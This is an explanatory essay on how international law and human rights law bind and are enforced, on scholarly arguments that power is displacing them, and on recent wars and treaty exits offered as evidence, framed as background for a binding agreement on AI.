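# The weakening of international law and human rights law, and what it means for binding agreements on AI

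## What are international law and human rights law, and what would it mean for power to replace them?

International law is the set of rules that states accept as legally binding on one another. States make these rules mainly through treaties, which are written agreements, and through custom, which develops from what states do. International human rights law is the part that sets out what a state owes to the people under its authority, including its own citizens. Most institutions in both fields were created after the Second World War.

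Many scholars, officials and human rights organisations now argue that this body of law constrains governments less than it used to, and that power increasingly decides what happens between them. In *Can International Law Survive?*, the law professor David Kaye (2026) recalls that the organisers of a 2024 symposium in California wavered over whether to ask if international law could thrive or if it could survive. By the time he wrote up the results, he thought the question was whether it could survive. Other writers think international law is continuing much as before, or changing form.

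The dispute matters for artificial intelligence because a binding agreement on AI between governments would be international law, and would have to hold among the same states. Much of the interest in such an agreement concerns transformative AI, meaning AI able to change economies, security and politics as much as the industrial revolution did. The term covers any technical design that has an effect of that size.

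### How a rule comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. The rules about treaties are themselves set out in a treaty, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which states concluded in 1969 and the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed in 1980. According to LegaCarta's guide to the convention, it largely wrote down existing custom, so its main rules also apply to states that have not joined it.

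A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and a treaty that one state extracts from another by unlawful force is void. A government often signs a treaty first and ratifies it later, and ratification formally commits the state internationally. Between signing and ratifying, the government must not defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. Once a treaty is in force, the parties must perform it in good faith, a principle lawyers call *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). A government cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform.

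States have two lawful ways to limit their obligations under a treaty. One is a reservation, a statement a state makes on joining that excludes or modifies certain provisions for itself. The treaty may forbid reservations, and a reservation must not contradict the treaty's object and purpose. If a state exempts itself from a clause, the other parties are also exempt from that clause in their dealings with it.

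A state can also withdraw from a treaty. Many treaties have an exit clause, and a state can always leave if all the parties agree. Without an exit clause or such agreement, it may leave only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give twelve months' notice. A state that leaves still has any duties that customary international law imposes on it. Lawful withdrawal is therefore different from breach, though commentators on the decline of international law often count them together.

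Custom is harder to identify. The usual test comes from the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for writing down and developing the law. A customary rule exists where there is a general practice and states accept that practice as law, and each element must be proved separately. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old, and states must follow it from a sense of legal right or duty, not just habit. Diplomatic letters, national court rulings and the conduct of armies count as evidence. Silence can also count if a state was able to react to a practice and the circumstances called for a reaction. Protests that seem to achieve nothing therefore have a legal use, because they stop a breach from passing as accepted practice. A state that objects clearly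 and persistently while a rule is forming is generally not bound by it.

A non-binding agreement is a declaration, pledge or code that states endorse without taking on a legal duty. A government that drops a pledge may damage its reputation, but it commits no legal wrong and owes no reparation. The line between binding and non-binding can shift over time, because a resolution cannot create customary law by itself but can be evidence of custom or help it develop. The International Law Commission's conclusions on identifying custom show how much influence a text without treaty force can have. *Identification of customary international law* records that the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them in December 2018, but commended them to anyone who has to work out what custom requires.

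### What happens after a breach

No world police force enforces these rules. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is the standard account of what follows a breach. The state in the wrong must stop and make full reparation by restoring what it took, paying compensation, or acknowledging the breach and apologising. If it refuses, the injured state may take countermeasures, suspending some of its own duties towards the wrongdoer to make it comply. The injured state should normally ask for compliance and offer to negotiate first. Its countermeasures must be proportionate, must end when the wrongdoer complies, and may not involve force.

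This is a legal form of reciprocity, in which a state keeps a rule because others keep it and answers a breach in kind. The Vienna Convention goes further for serious breaches. If the treaty is between two states, the victim may end it entirely. If it has more parties, any innocent party may suspend its own performance, provided the treaty is one where a breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others. An arms limit is an example, since one state's cheating leaves the others exposed.

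Reputation, like reciprocity, can encourage states to keep their agreements. A government known for breaking its word may find that others refuse to sign with it or demand stricter terms, though scholars disagree about how much this fear influences governments. States can also impose sanctions, such as trade bans and asset freezes, either on their own initiative or because the UN Security Council orders them to. A Harvard Law School primer (2024) describes the Council and the International Court of Justice as the only UN organs that can issue binding obligations, and notes that many of the provisions for cooperation between them remain underused.

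Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions. *Rule of Law or Rule by Law?*, a 2026 paper from the Pune International Centre, an Indian think tank, concludes from the veto and the need for consent that enforcement against powerful states is structurally impossible. This is true of enforcement through the Council, where a permanent member can shield itself and its friends, but too strong for the whole system, because a trading partner can suspend trade concessions without a Council vote.

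The International Court of Justice, in The Hague, hears disputes only between states and only with their consent. The Court recognises three forms of consent: two states may agree to submit a particular dispute, both may belong to one of the more than 300 treaties that send disputes to the Court, or each may have declared in advance that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any state that has done the same. The United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* listed 74 states with such declarations in mid-2024, well under half of the UN's 193 members. Some declarations allow a state to narrow its acceptance later. Canada's, as reproduced in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, lets it add new exceptions at any time, with effect from the moment of notice.

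Judgments of the International Court of Justice bind the parties and cannot be appealed. Most states obey them, according to UN News' *What is the International Court of Justice and why does it matter?* (2024), which gives no count. If the losing state refuses to comply, the other can turn only to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto enforcement.

National courts, unlike international courts, have police and bailiffs to carry out their orders, but they vary widely in how much international law they apply. Kaye writes that US constitutional law developed outside the international human rights framework. He adds that the Supreme Court has "strangled" the Alien Tort Statute as a means of holding multinational companies to account. Foreigners had used this old federal law to sue over serious abuses. Paul Hoffman, a leading litigator under the statute, is now exploring an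 alternative, which is to bring ordinary civil claims based on foreign law in American courts.

### Why human rights law is a special case

The UN Charter of 1945 made promoting human rights one of the UN's purposes. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights followed in 1948, with thirty articles on civil, political, economic, social and cultural rights, but it was not binding. In 1966, states turned its contents into treaty duties through the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. They later added other treaties, including one against torture.

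Committees of experts monitor how states carry out these treaties. The Human Rights Council, a body of governments that meets in Geneva, works through independent rapporteurs, investigations and the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments review each state's human rights record in turn. None of these bodies can force a state to do anything. Regional courts come closer to having that power. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in San José deal with complaints that begin with individuals. The International Court of Justice cannot hear cases brought by individuals. Africa also has a human rights court.

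Kaye credits this system with the freedom of individuals and communities around the world. He also thinks its founders "lost their nerve" in the 1940s, when they included human rights among the UN's purposes but did not make them clearly enforceable.

Human rights treaties are weak partly because governments are timid, but also because governments gain little directly from each other's compliance. In a trade or arms treaty, each government gives something up to get something from the others. In a human rights treaty, each government promises the others that it will treat people at home in a certain way. If it keeps that promise, the others may see fewer refugees or better treatment of their own citizens abroad, but the main beneficiaries are people who are not parties to the treaty.

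The usual remedies for a broken treaty work badly for human rights promises. If one government tortures its prisoners, another cannot sensibly respond by torturing its own, and the law forbids it. The Vienna Convention's rule on suspending a treaty after a breach does not cover the clauses that protect people in humanitarian treaties, and the International Law Commission says countermeasures may not affect fundamental human rights. Reservations also lose the two-way effect that normally discourages them. Opting out of a tariff clause can hurt a state because its partners may then opt out towards it, but a state that opts out of a clause on fair trials loses nothing when its partners gain the same freedom.

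The International Law Commission says any state may demand an end to the breach of a duty owed to the international community as a whole. A state may also do so when the duty is owed to a group of states that includes it and that set up the duty to protect a common interest. The Gambia, acting for the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, sued Myanmar on this basis over the Rohingya minority, and in January 2020 it won an order that Myanmar protect them, according to UN News. It is less clear what else such a state may do. The Commission kept open the state's right to take "lawful measures" but did not settle which measures those are.

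An agreement on AI could resemble either kind of treaty, depending on whether it protects states from one another or people from their own governments.

### Four ideas that people run together

Between states, the rule of law means that the same rules apply to strong and weak states, and that strong states do not have the final say on what those rules require. Under rule by law, a government keeps statutes, courts and treaties but uses them to get its way instead of being restrained by them. The Pune International Centre distinguishes the two by whether law is an independent check on power or its most refined instrument. *The Rule of Law under Pressure* finds populist and authoritarian leaders within states using the language of the rule of law to make their actions seem legitimate.

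Under rule by power, strength and bargaining decide outcomes between states, and legal rules restrain the strong little or not at all. This can happen without any state renouncing the law. *Selective Legalism and China's Ordercraft* describes a strategy of staying inside institutions and talking about compliance while avoiding binding rulings. Weaker states then have to negotiate over rights that a court might have confirmed, and the stronger side can turn the situation it has created on the ground into a "settlement".

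The "rules-based international order" is a political phrase for the whole post-1945 system of rules and institutions, and it is wider and vaguer than international law. The phrase's sharpest critic in Kaye's collection is Chimène Keitner, a law professor and former Counselor on International Law at the US State Department (Just Security, *Chimène Keitner*). Kaye reports her argument that the phrase replaces talk of complying with international law and "legitimizes selective compliance and double standards" among the states that claim to defend the order. The Biden administration favoured the phrase, but Kaye adds that the Trump administration has dropped it.

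The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a defence of the term "rules-based order". It disputes the suggestion, which it attributes to China and Russia, that agreed law is clearly separate from political interest. It argues that even basic ideas such as sovereignty are so contested that all sides in Ukraine and Gaza claim legal authority. This is a fair observation, but it does not fully answer Keitner's point. International law has agreed methods for interpreting a disputed text and, where states consent, judges to apply them. "Rules-based order" has neither, so a government can stretch its meaning with less risk of correction.

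On 23 February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Human Rights Council that "the rule of law is being outmuscled by the rule of force" (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Human Rights Council*). He told governments that human rights instruments are "not a menu", and he blamed political choices, not a lack of knowledge, tools or institutions. Ada Derana's *Human rights are under assault, says UN Secretary General* (2026) describes the UN human rights system he was defending as in "survival mode" after funding cuts and a US withdrawal.

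The speech was an appeal and offered little measurement. It described two dangers that are easy to confuse. The first is force that ignores the rules. The second, which Guterres warned against in closing, is a new rulebook written by the powerful, in which "the vulnerable have no rights and the powerful have no limits". This is closer to rule by law. The Standard's *UN chief decries global rise of 'rule of force'* (2026) reports that at the same session the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, criticised leaders who claim "exceptional status". Leaders who claim an exception are still making an argument about a rule, not simply ignoring it.

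### A strong state that pleads the law

Nicaragua's case against the United States shows that a state can break international law while still defending its conduct in legal terms. In the 1980s the United States backed the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. In its 1986 judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for laying mines in Nicaraguan waters in early 1984 and for certain attacks on ports, oil installations and a naval base. The United States had invoked collective self-defence, the legal right to help another state that has suffered an armed attack, rather than claim to be above the law.

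The judges rejected that defence by twelve votes to three, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders*. They also found that custom had not come to include a general right to intervene in support of another country's opposition, partly because the United States itself had relied only on the "classic" rules and had asserted no new right. A powerful state had therefore helped to confirm the existing rules by relying on them to defend its conduct.

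The United States refused to accept or obey the judgment. When Nicaragua went to the Security Council, the United States vetoed the resolution, UN News recounts. Power determined the practical outcome, but the case does not completely fit rule by power, because an independent court tested the US justification and left the prohibition on force intact. It was not successful rule by law either, because the United States used legal argument for its own ends but could not control the court's answer. A legal excuse from a strong state is therefore weak evidence of restraint, and somewhat better evidence that the state still finds it useful to be seen as law-abiding.

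*Don’t Let International Law Get In the Way of Peace and Prosperity*, a January 2026 speech from the office of the US Trade Representative, argues that international law must not stand in the way of peace, prosperity or national sovereignty. It says that "International law cannot be a suicide pact" and cites the 800,000 people who died in Rwanda while the Security Council deliberated. The complaint about paralysis is serious, but the argument differs from Washington's defence in the 1980s, which was that it had acted within the rule. The speech makes no claim of compliance, so no court can test its position in the same way.

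Power replaces law to the extent that strong states stop giving reasons that others can check, or face no consequences when those reasons fail the check. The United States showed in the 1980s that it could lose in court and continue as before. Kaye traces its present attitudes back to at least the Reagan administration, but calls the current rejection of legal norms unprecedented in scope and depth.

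## Why do some scholars say power is displacing international law?

Most scholars who say that power is displacing law accept that strong states broke the rules long before 2025. They argue that the law has now lost something that supported it, but they disagree about what. The candidates include American backing, the legal equality of states, governments' willingness to pay for enforcement, and democracy inside the most powerful countries. How much law they expect to survive depends on which of these they think is gone.

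### Law that grew up with American power

*The End of the U.S.-Backed International Order* (Hakimi and Cogan, 2025) starts from the idea that international law and national power depend on each other. Law has authority because states make it together, but it needs powerful states to carry out its policies and enforce its rules. When those states work through legal procedures, they gain a legitimacy that success alone would not give them. The arrangement is conditional, because a powerful state will look for ways around a rule that blocks its most important goals, and other states will resist if its demands become excessive.

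Hakimi and Cogan's next premise is that the United States, the main power in this partnership after 1945, shaped the law in four ways. It conducted an unusual amount of international business through law. It built permanent institutions and funded them, giving more than $21 billion to 179 international bodies in the 2022 fiscal year. It supported existing states and their borders, for example by helping to reverse Iraq's annexation of Kuwait. It also promoted rules on trade, corruption, health and the environment that reached far into governments' domestic affairs.

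If the law worked best when aligned with American power, and the United States stops supporting it, then the law's content and institutions will have to change. Other powers, some of them illiberal, will shape what comes next. Hakimi and Cogan think even the habit of conducting international relations through law may not last.

Hakimi and Cogan deny that the system ever relied entirely on the United States, or that losing American support will be enough to bring it down. They also say that their essay assumes the decline of American power and does not prove it. That assumption covers both a loss of strength and a loss of support for the law, and either can happen without the other. What happened in 2025 and 2026 seems closer to a strong country withdrawing its support, because the United States left international bodies and kept using force abroad. By their reasoning, this is worse for the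 law than American weakness, because a strong state that has left the partnership can also work against the law.

### The objection that it was always so

An obvious objection is that great powers have always broken rules that got in their way. Hakimi and Cogan themselves give much of the evidence for this: the 2003 invasion of Iraq, expansive claims of self-defence, defiance of the International Court of Justice, and treaties that the United States helped to write but never joined. In Kaye's collection, the former State Department lawyer Todd Buchwald examines three cases in which the American use of force was hard to reconcile with the law. According to Kaye, these are President Kennedy's naval quarantine of Cuba, the 1999 air war over Kosovo and the invasion of Iraq. Opinio Juris' *Never-ending War* (2026) looks at cases from Vietnam to Iran and finds a longstanding practice of coercive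 intervention based on a broad reading of the right of self-defence.

Lawyers have felt this kind of despair before. *International Legal Theory and Constructive Thinking* (2026), published on the German public law blog Verfassungsblog, introduces a debate among legal theorists, one of whom, Marcel Brus, is reminded of the Cold War by today's anxieties. The editors disagree with him about the scale, describing a crisis that has reached a level never seen before.

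Ahmed and Tzouvala argue in *Something Old and Something New*, an essay for the Law and Political Economy Project, that American violations of international law need little explanation. They think the anomaly is that the United States ever committed itself to that law, if only in words, and worked so hard to spread its own interpretations of it. Their explanation is that advances in logistics during the Second World War made it much easier to move goods without controlling territory, while synthetic rubber made colonies in Southeast Asia less valuable. The United States could therefore accept the end of formal empire, as long as the new governments ran their economies in ways that broadly suited it.

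This helps the "always so" case less than it first seems to, because a commitment that depended on particular conditions can end when those conditions do. Ahmed and Tzouvala think this one is ending. They reject both the liberal view that Trump is an aberration and the view on the left that he is carrying on as his predecessors did. They write that earlier American wars came with at least a promise of democracy or reconstruction, whereas destruction and social collapse are now openly acceptable results.

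They do see economic coercion as continuous with the old order. The rule that voids treaties imposed by unlawful force does not cover economic pressure, because Western states insisted on excluding it. A government that threatens tariffs to get a signature is therefore stretching the old rules more than breaking them.

The long record of breaches shows that lawbreaking is not new. It is much weaker evidence against Hakimi and Cogan's argument, which is about the support the United States gave the law between breaches, and sometimes during them. To rebut that argument, a critic would have to show that the United States still funds international institutions, joins them and argues its case in them about as much as it used to.

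### Rulers, favours and tribute

*Further Back to the Future* (Goddard and Newman, 2025) argues that some political scientists are wrong to expect a return to a Westphalian order. In that order, named after the 1648 Peace of Westphalia, sovereign states are legally equal, stay out of one another's internal affairs and form alliances to balance any state that becomes too strong. A government trying to balance power in this way would keep Canada and Denmark as allies and put pressure on its rivals. The Trump administration has instead sought deals with Russia and China while questioning its allies' authority over their own territory.

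Goddard and Newman call the alternative "neo-royalism". Its main actors are cliques, which are small networks of relatives, loyalists and wealthy backers around a single ruler. A clique aims to secure a lasting place at the top of a hierarchy, and it recognises only a few rival cliques as equals. It keeps its position by taking tribute and giving protection, access or exemptions in return. The ruler justifies all this by claiming to be exceptional, whether through divine favour or personal genius, rather than by following the rules that justify an ordinary government.

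These scholars see American trade policy as an example of power displacing law. Trump's advisers spoke of starting ninety negotiations in ninety days, and countries that failed to reach a deal faced higher tariffs, with no general rule to rely on. Qatar's royal family gave the president an aircraft. In Vietnam, the Trump family's company reportedly bypassed the normal permit process for a $1.5 billion property development. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of revenue in exchange for wider access to the Chinese market.

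If this is the emerging order, it undermines international law because treaties assume that states are legal equals and that a promise binds a state no matter who governs it. A bargain between two rulers depends on their relationship and may not outlast either of them. For the same reason, Goddard and Newman expect successions to be dangerous, with periodic bursts of violence as power passes from one ruler to the next.

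However, most of the evidence comes from one administration's first months, and some of it fits ordinary national bargaining just as well. Nvidia's payments, for example, go to the US government, and any state short of revenue might like such an arrangement. Ahmed and Tzouvala provide some separate support for the theory. They describe Trump's Board of Peace as a deliberately flimsy replacement for the UN Security Council, closer in legal form to a corporation than to an international organisation, with open deal-making as part of the invitation to join.

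China is a bigger difficulty for the theory, as Goddard and Newman acknowledge. It did very well under the liberal order, Xi Jinping presents himself as a defender of rules, and his campaign against corruption is hard to reconcile with a system of tribute. If China does not fit, neo-royalism might describe how one president conducts foreign policy rather than how the world is organised. Goddard and Newman describe neo-royalism as an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model, and as only one contender to replace the liberal order.

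### Failures on every front

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues from failures across many areas of international law in *Eric Posner sees the web of treaties, conventions and institutions*, a 2025 essay. Russia annexed Ukrainian territory, and China used violence to expand its control in the South China Sea. The World Trade Organization's appeal body cannot function. The international courts do little of what their founders hoped for, refugee law has provoked a backlash in the countries that receive migrants, and human rights law is "in tatters". Posner wrote the essay before Trump's second inauguration, so his argument does not rely on that term.

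Posner first points to public anger at globalisation, which people came to associate with job losses, uncontrolled migration and financial crises. He also argues that international law exists only as far as states are willing and able to enforce it, whereas many officials and commentators in the 1990s believed it would enforce itself as bureaucracies absorbed it and public opinion came to support it. A government that imposes sanctions or breaks off relations may hurt itself as much as the state it is punishing. Meanwhile the law had spread into family life, religion and the running of the economy, so it obstructed more of what governments wanted to do, and they had less reason to make sacrifices to uphold it.

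Posner's list of failures is less convincing than his explanation. He counts breaches without comparing them with the times states complied, and some of his examples are American interventions from earlier decades, which makes it hard to say when the decline began. Investment law is an odd item to include. Posner complains that multinational companies used investment treaties to stop poor countries from passing economic and environmental reforms, but a treaty that can stop a government from legislating has a considerable effect, even if it is a bad one.

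The argument about cost can be tested. If it is right, rules that need outside punishment should weaken, while rules that governments follow for their own convenience should hold. Posner expects something like this. Before the 1990s, he writes, international law mostly protected sovereignty, coordinated practical matters such as borders, time zones and shipping, and tried with less success to limit the worst violence. Quite a few states have long wanted to go back to that, and he thinks the United States under Trump may join them. He therefore concludes that international law will shrink, which is much milder than the "ruins" he describes at the start.

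### A law that suits authoritarians

In *Dystopian International Law*, Marko Milanovic (2026) argues that the quality of the international order depends largely on the quality of national governments, because power is still concentrated at the national level. He does not blame badly written rules. Mexico has more murders than Sweden, but a better-drafted murder law would not fix that, and he thinks the same is true of the laws of war in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine. International rules could not have saved democracy where it has declined, either. Hungary and Turkey both belonged to European institutions with strong democratic commitments, but those commitments did not stop their leaders from weakening democracy.

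Milanovic sees three possible futures. One is total collapse, perhaps through a world war. Another is a recovery of the liberal order, which he thinks is the least likely in the near term. He expects the third, a partial collapse in which authoritarian governments dominate, though he declines to estimate how likely it is.

In that middle future, much of international law would keep working. Aircraft would still cross borders under the existing rules, and new legal arrangements for trade might replace the present ones. Human rights law and international criminal law would suffer most. Governments could weaken them without repealing them, by letting mandates expire, taking cases away from courts, and appointing obedient judges and experts, while still praising the rules.

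He worries most about the prohibitions on force and conquest, but he does not assume that autocracies will abandon them. He points out that China has a better record on the use of force than many Western democracies. He overstates the case when he writes that China has fought no war since Korea, because it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

Authoritarianism also explains only part of the damage. Milanovic concedes that Israel is a democracy, though in his view a rapidly failing one, and that other democracies have assisted or tolerated its violations in Gaza, and he admits that Western arguments for stretching the right of self-defence made it easier for Vladimir Putin to use similar ones.

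Much of this picture comes from *How Authoritarians Use International Law* (Ginsburg 2020), which gives the best reason to say that international law is changing rather than declining. Ginsburg observes that authoritarian governments are putting a great deal of work into international law. They cite sovereignty and non-interference against foreign critics, and they write new rules that help them pursue opponents abroad.

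One of his examples is the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which China, Russia and four Central Asian states founded in 2001. Its treaties require members to cooperate against the "three evils" of terrorism, extremism and separatism. Global law already dealt with terrorism, but the other two were new international wrongs, at least within the region. Some of these treaties contain clauses that override conflicting obligations under outside treaties.

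Negotiations over cybercrime are a longer test of the same idea. The Council of Europe adopted a convention on cybercrime in 2001, and countries outside Europe also joined. Russia and China wanted a global treaty to supersede it. In late 2019 the UN General Assembly voted to begin drafting one, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions, and the large Western democracies voted against. Milanovic notes that the new UN convention opened for signature in Hanoi in 2025, even though the invasion of Ukraine had damaged Russia's reputation. The convention lets states exchange electronic evidence about many kinds of serious crime, a power that a government could misuse to prosecute dissidents. Western negotiators secured human rights safeguards, though weaker ones than they had wanted, and Milanovic leaves open who won.

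Governments would be unlikely to spend six years on a treaty if they thought international law was finished. But the law Ginsburg describes constrains governments less than the law it competes with. Authoritarian governments prefer soft commitments and dialogue, and they avoid letting outsiders settle disputes, which favours the stronger party. International law can therefore remain active while its content changes in ways that leave weaker states more exposed to pressure from stronger ones. Some weaker states will still go to court when they can. Qatar took complaints to the International Court of Justice and the World Trade Organization after Saudi Arabia and other neighbours cut relations with it in 2017.

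### Rivals who still want the law

Gemma Lligadas González, in Verfassungsblog's *Structural Rivalry, Hegemonic Contestation, and the Dynamic Resilience of International Law* (2026), goes further and argues that rivalry between states sustains international law. She builds on the Finnish legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi, who describes states as competing to have their own preferences accepted as universal rules. A state that succeeds gets more than it could by force, because other states come to treat its advantages as legitimate. She concludes that Trump is mistaken to think American dominance can do without international law, because by giving up its influence over what the rules mean, the United States lets its competitors shape them.

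Her main evidence is a 2025 summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, where America's chief rivals presented themselves as defenders of international law. She notes that they speak of the "rule of international law", which stresses sovereignty and consent, and avoid the fuller idea of a rule of law that also limits what governments may do.

Summit speeches are easy to make, and Russia was fighting a war of conquest in Ukraine when its leaders made these. The cybercrime treaty is better evidence for her view, and so is China's funding of the UN. Ginsburg reported in 2020 that China was the second-largest contributor to the UN's budget. Hakimi and Cogan would accept much of her argument, since they too observe that critics of the American-backed order rarely want a world without law. But they doubt whether anyone will take on the work the United States used to do, and a state can compete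 over the meaning of a rule without helping to enforce it for others.

Part of the disagreement also comes from different views of what law is for. Review of Democracy's *The Difficult Target* (2026), which introduces an interview with Koskenniemi, observes that people who announce the death of international law understand it as a framework for restraining states. Their argument is reasonable if law is understood that way, but someone who sees law mainly as a language in which governments compete will still find plenty of it.

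### How to tell decline from change

The reasons governments give for breaking rules are better evidence of whether international law is stable, changing or declining than the number of breaches, because all sides agree that states break rules. If the law is stable, a government that breaks a rule will offer a legal defense of roughly the usual quality, and other governments will respond with legal arguments of their own. If the law is changing, governments will still argue in legal terms but will appeal to different rules, in different institutions. If the law is declining, governments will offer few legal reasons or only perfunctory ones, and other governments will stop replying.

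In *International Law and its Scholarship in the Time of Monsters* (2025), Anne Peters, a director of the Max Planck Institute for international law in Heidelberg, writes that Putin abuses the language of international law, Israel stretches the rules of armed conflict, and Trump pushes the law aside. Putin and Israel still make legal claims that others can dispute. Milanovic quotes Peters's warning that international law loses its modest role as a language of international relations once states stop paying it even lip service. Two writers on Verfassungsblog make the same argument about the American raid in Venezuela in January 2026, citing George Orwell's remark that "hypocrisy implies a moral code". They think abandoning legal justification may do more harm than distorting the law.

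The best recent evidence of decline is how the United States justified its intervention in Venezuela. In 2003 it based its case for invading Iraq on a Security Council authorisation that was more than ten years old and on vague talk of pre-emptive self-defence. NUS Centre for International Law's *What Trump's Intervention in Venezuela reveals about International Law* finds those arguments hardly convincing but counts them as some engagement with the law. In 2026 the United States openly advertised its interest in Venezuela's oil when justifying its actions. A Völkerrechtsblog post that compares the two cases and looks at how other states reacted concludes that international law has lost its "discursive power". The United States may engage with the law even less on matters other than the use of force. Peters (2025), in *Kampf ohne Regeln* ("Fighting without rules"), says that when Washington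 imposes tariffs or deports foreigners in breach of treaties, it does not even mention the rules concerned.

The United States did, however, offer a legal justification for its attacks on Iran. Its ambassador to the UN, Michael Waltz, told the Security Council in a letter on 10 March 2026 that they were "necessary and proportionate" self-defence, according to McBrien (2026) in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*. Waltz (2026) also reserved the right to use further force under the UN Charter and customary law. The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran's 'Aggression' Over Decades* reports that the State Department's Legal Adviser later added an argument based on decades of Iranian aggression.

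The legal case was weak. Article 51 of the Charter requires a state to report self-defence to the Council immediately, so the letter was the minimum required, and it came ten days after the bombing began. Brian Finucane, who once helped to draft such letters, dismisses it in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*. The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025), sent after the earlier strikes on Iran, had cited collective self-defence and the pursuit of "vital United States interests" in the same sentence, though national interest is not a legal ground for using force. Opinio Juris calls the Legal Adviser's work "perfunctory" and cites it alongside Trump's statement that his own morality is what limits him.

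How governments reply to a state's excuses for using force matters as much as the excuses. In a detailed letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), Iran called the American claim legally unfounded. After the 2026 attack, writers in Just Security found a wide gap between international lawyers, who broadly agreed that it was illegal, and the many governments that reacted mildly or even supported it. These reactions are hard to interpret. Governments may now accept a wider right of self-defence, in which case they are helping to change the rule, or they may have thought the law was irrelevant, which would mean it is in decline. The writers suspect the second, and see a growing belief among policymakers that international law offers no workable way of handling the most serious problems.

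The three descriptions therefore fit different parts of the law. The cybercrime treaty and the "three evils" look like change. American practice on tariffs looks like decline, if Peters is right. The United States still submits legal justifications for using force, and although it puts less into them than it did in 2003, it is still some way from giving up on legal argument.

Government lawyers are also likely to keep writing letters of legal justification for some time after their leaders have stopped listening to them. Better evidence that law still restrains a government would be a plan it dropped because its lawyers could not defend it, but such decisions rarely become public.

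## Which wars, threats and treaty exits are offered as evidence?

Writers who think international law is in decline usually point to wars and threats of war, and to American withdrawals from treaties and international bodies. These events are not equally strong evidence of decline. Leaving a treaty on proper notice breaks no rule, unlike invading a neighbour. A leader who claims another country's territory without any legal argument rejects the rule against invasion itself, even without using force.

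### The ban on force and its old gaps

The rule at stake in most of the wars is Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bars states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or independence. The exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack and action the Security Council authorises. War was a lawful way to settle disputes for centuries before the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, as Hathaway and Patrick recount in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?* (2025).

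They credit the ban with preventing war between the most powerful countries since 1945, although Chinese and American armies did fight in Korea. They also credit it with making conquest and gunboat diplomacy rare. No UN member has disappeared through conquest, and states seldom have to sign treaties under threat of invasion, as was once common. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a broad coalition drove it out.

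It is hard to say how much of this peace the law produced. Hathaway and Patrick accept that nuclear weapons and trade also held the great powers back, but argue that law shaped what states expected of one another when they used their strength. The contrast with earlier times may also be overstated. Goettlich (2025) argues in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves* that European international law already meaningfully limited conquest in the nineteenth century.

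The ban always had gaps. Other governments often tolerated Cold War interventions to topple unfriendly regimes, armed action to stop atrocities, counterterrorist operations in fragile states, and limited strikes on weapons programmes. Great powers, above all the United States, had far more freedom to act than small states. Hathaway and Patrick think this double standard damaged the ban's legitimacy but may also have helped it last, because powerful states could pursue their interests without rejecting it.

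### Taking territory: Ukraine and the South China Sea

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Putin claimed self-defence and accused Ukraine of genocide in the eastern region of Donbas. Few governments believed him. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly deplored the invasion by 141 votes to 5. In February 2025 a resolution backing Ukraine's territorial integrity won only 93 votes, and the United States voted against it alongside Russia. The two texts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that support for enforcing the ban on invading other states has fallen more than belief in the ban itself.

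By December 2026 the war was almost five years old and the sides were still negotiating. Russia was demanding about 5,200 square kilometres of the Donbas that its army had failed to capture, according to The Moscow Times' *Украина отвергла предложение Трампа о пересмотре границ Донбасса* (2026). Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) describes an American plan under which Ukraine would give up joining NATO in return for investment and membership of the European Union, while Russia would get lighter sanctions. In November, the United States also proposed redrawing the boundaries of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, but Ukraine refused. Zelensky said nobody had raised the idea before, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington’s negotiation tactics* (2026). AP's *Russia-Ukraine talks yield prisoner exchange but no major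 progress toward peace* (2026) reports that talks in Abu Dhabi that month achieved little beyond a prisoner exchange. On 4 December, American, European and Ukrainian officials met to agree a common position before further talks with Russia, according to Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026).

In August 2025 Hathaway and Patrick thought Putin was close to a settlement that would in effect give him much of the land he had taken. More than a year later he did not have one. An eventual ceasefire could leave Russian troops in place without conceding that Russia owns the land, and Ukraine could go on claiming it. A treaty that transfers the land would be much worse for the rule against taking land by force, because other states would have to choose between honouring the peace and honouring the Vienna Convention's bar on treaties obtained by force.

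The sanctions are another test, because they are supposed to last until Russia complies. According to h.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Trump announced a deal with Putin on 9 October 2026 to let Russian diesel back on to American and world markets while the occupation continued, and Zelensky called the decision unfair and dishonest.

China's conduct in the South China Sea is a slower-moving example. China has seized disputed rocks and reefs there and built military bases on them. The Philippines took it to arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in 2016 the tribunal ruled largely in the Philippines' favour. China argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction and ignored the award. The United States and its allies called on China to comply, although the United States has never joined the convention.

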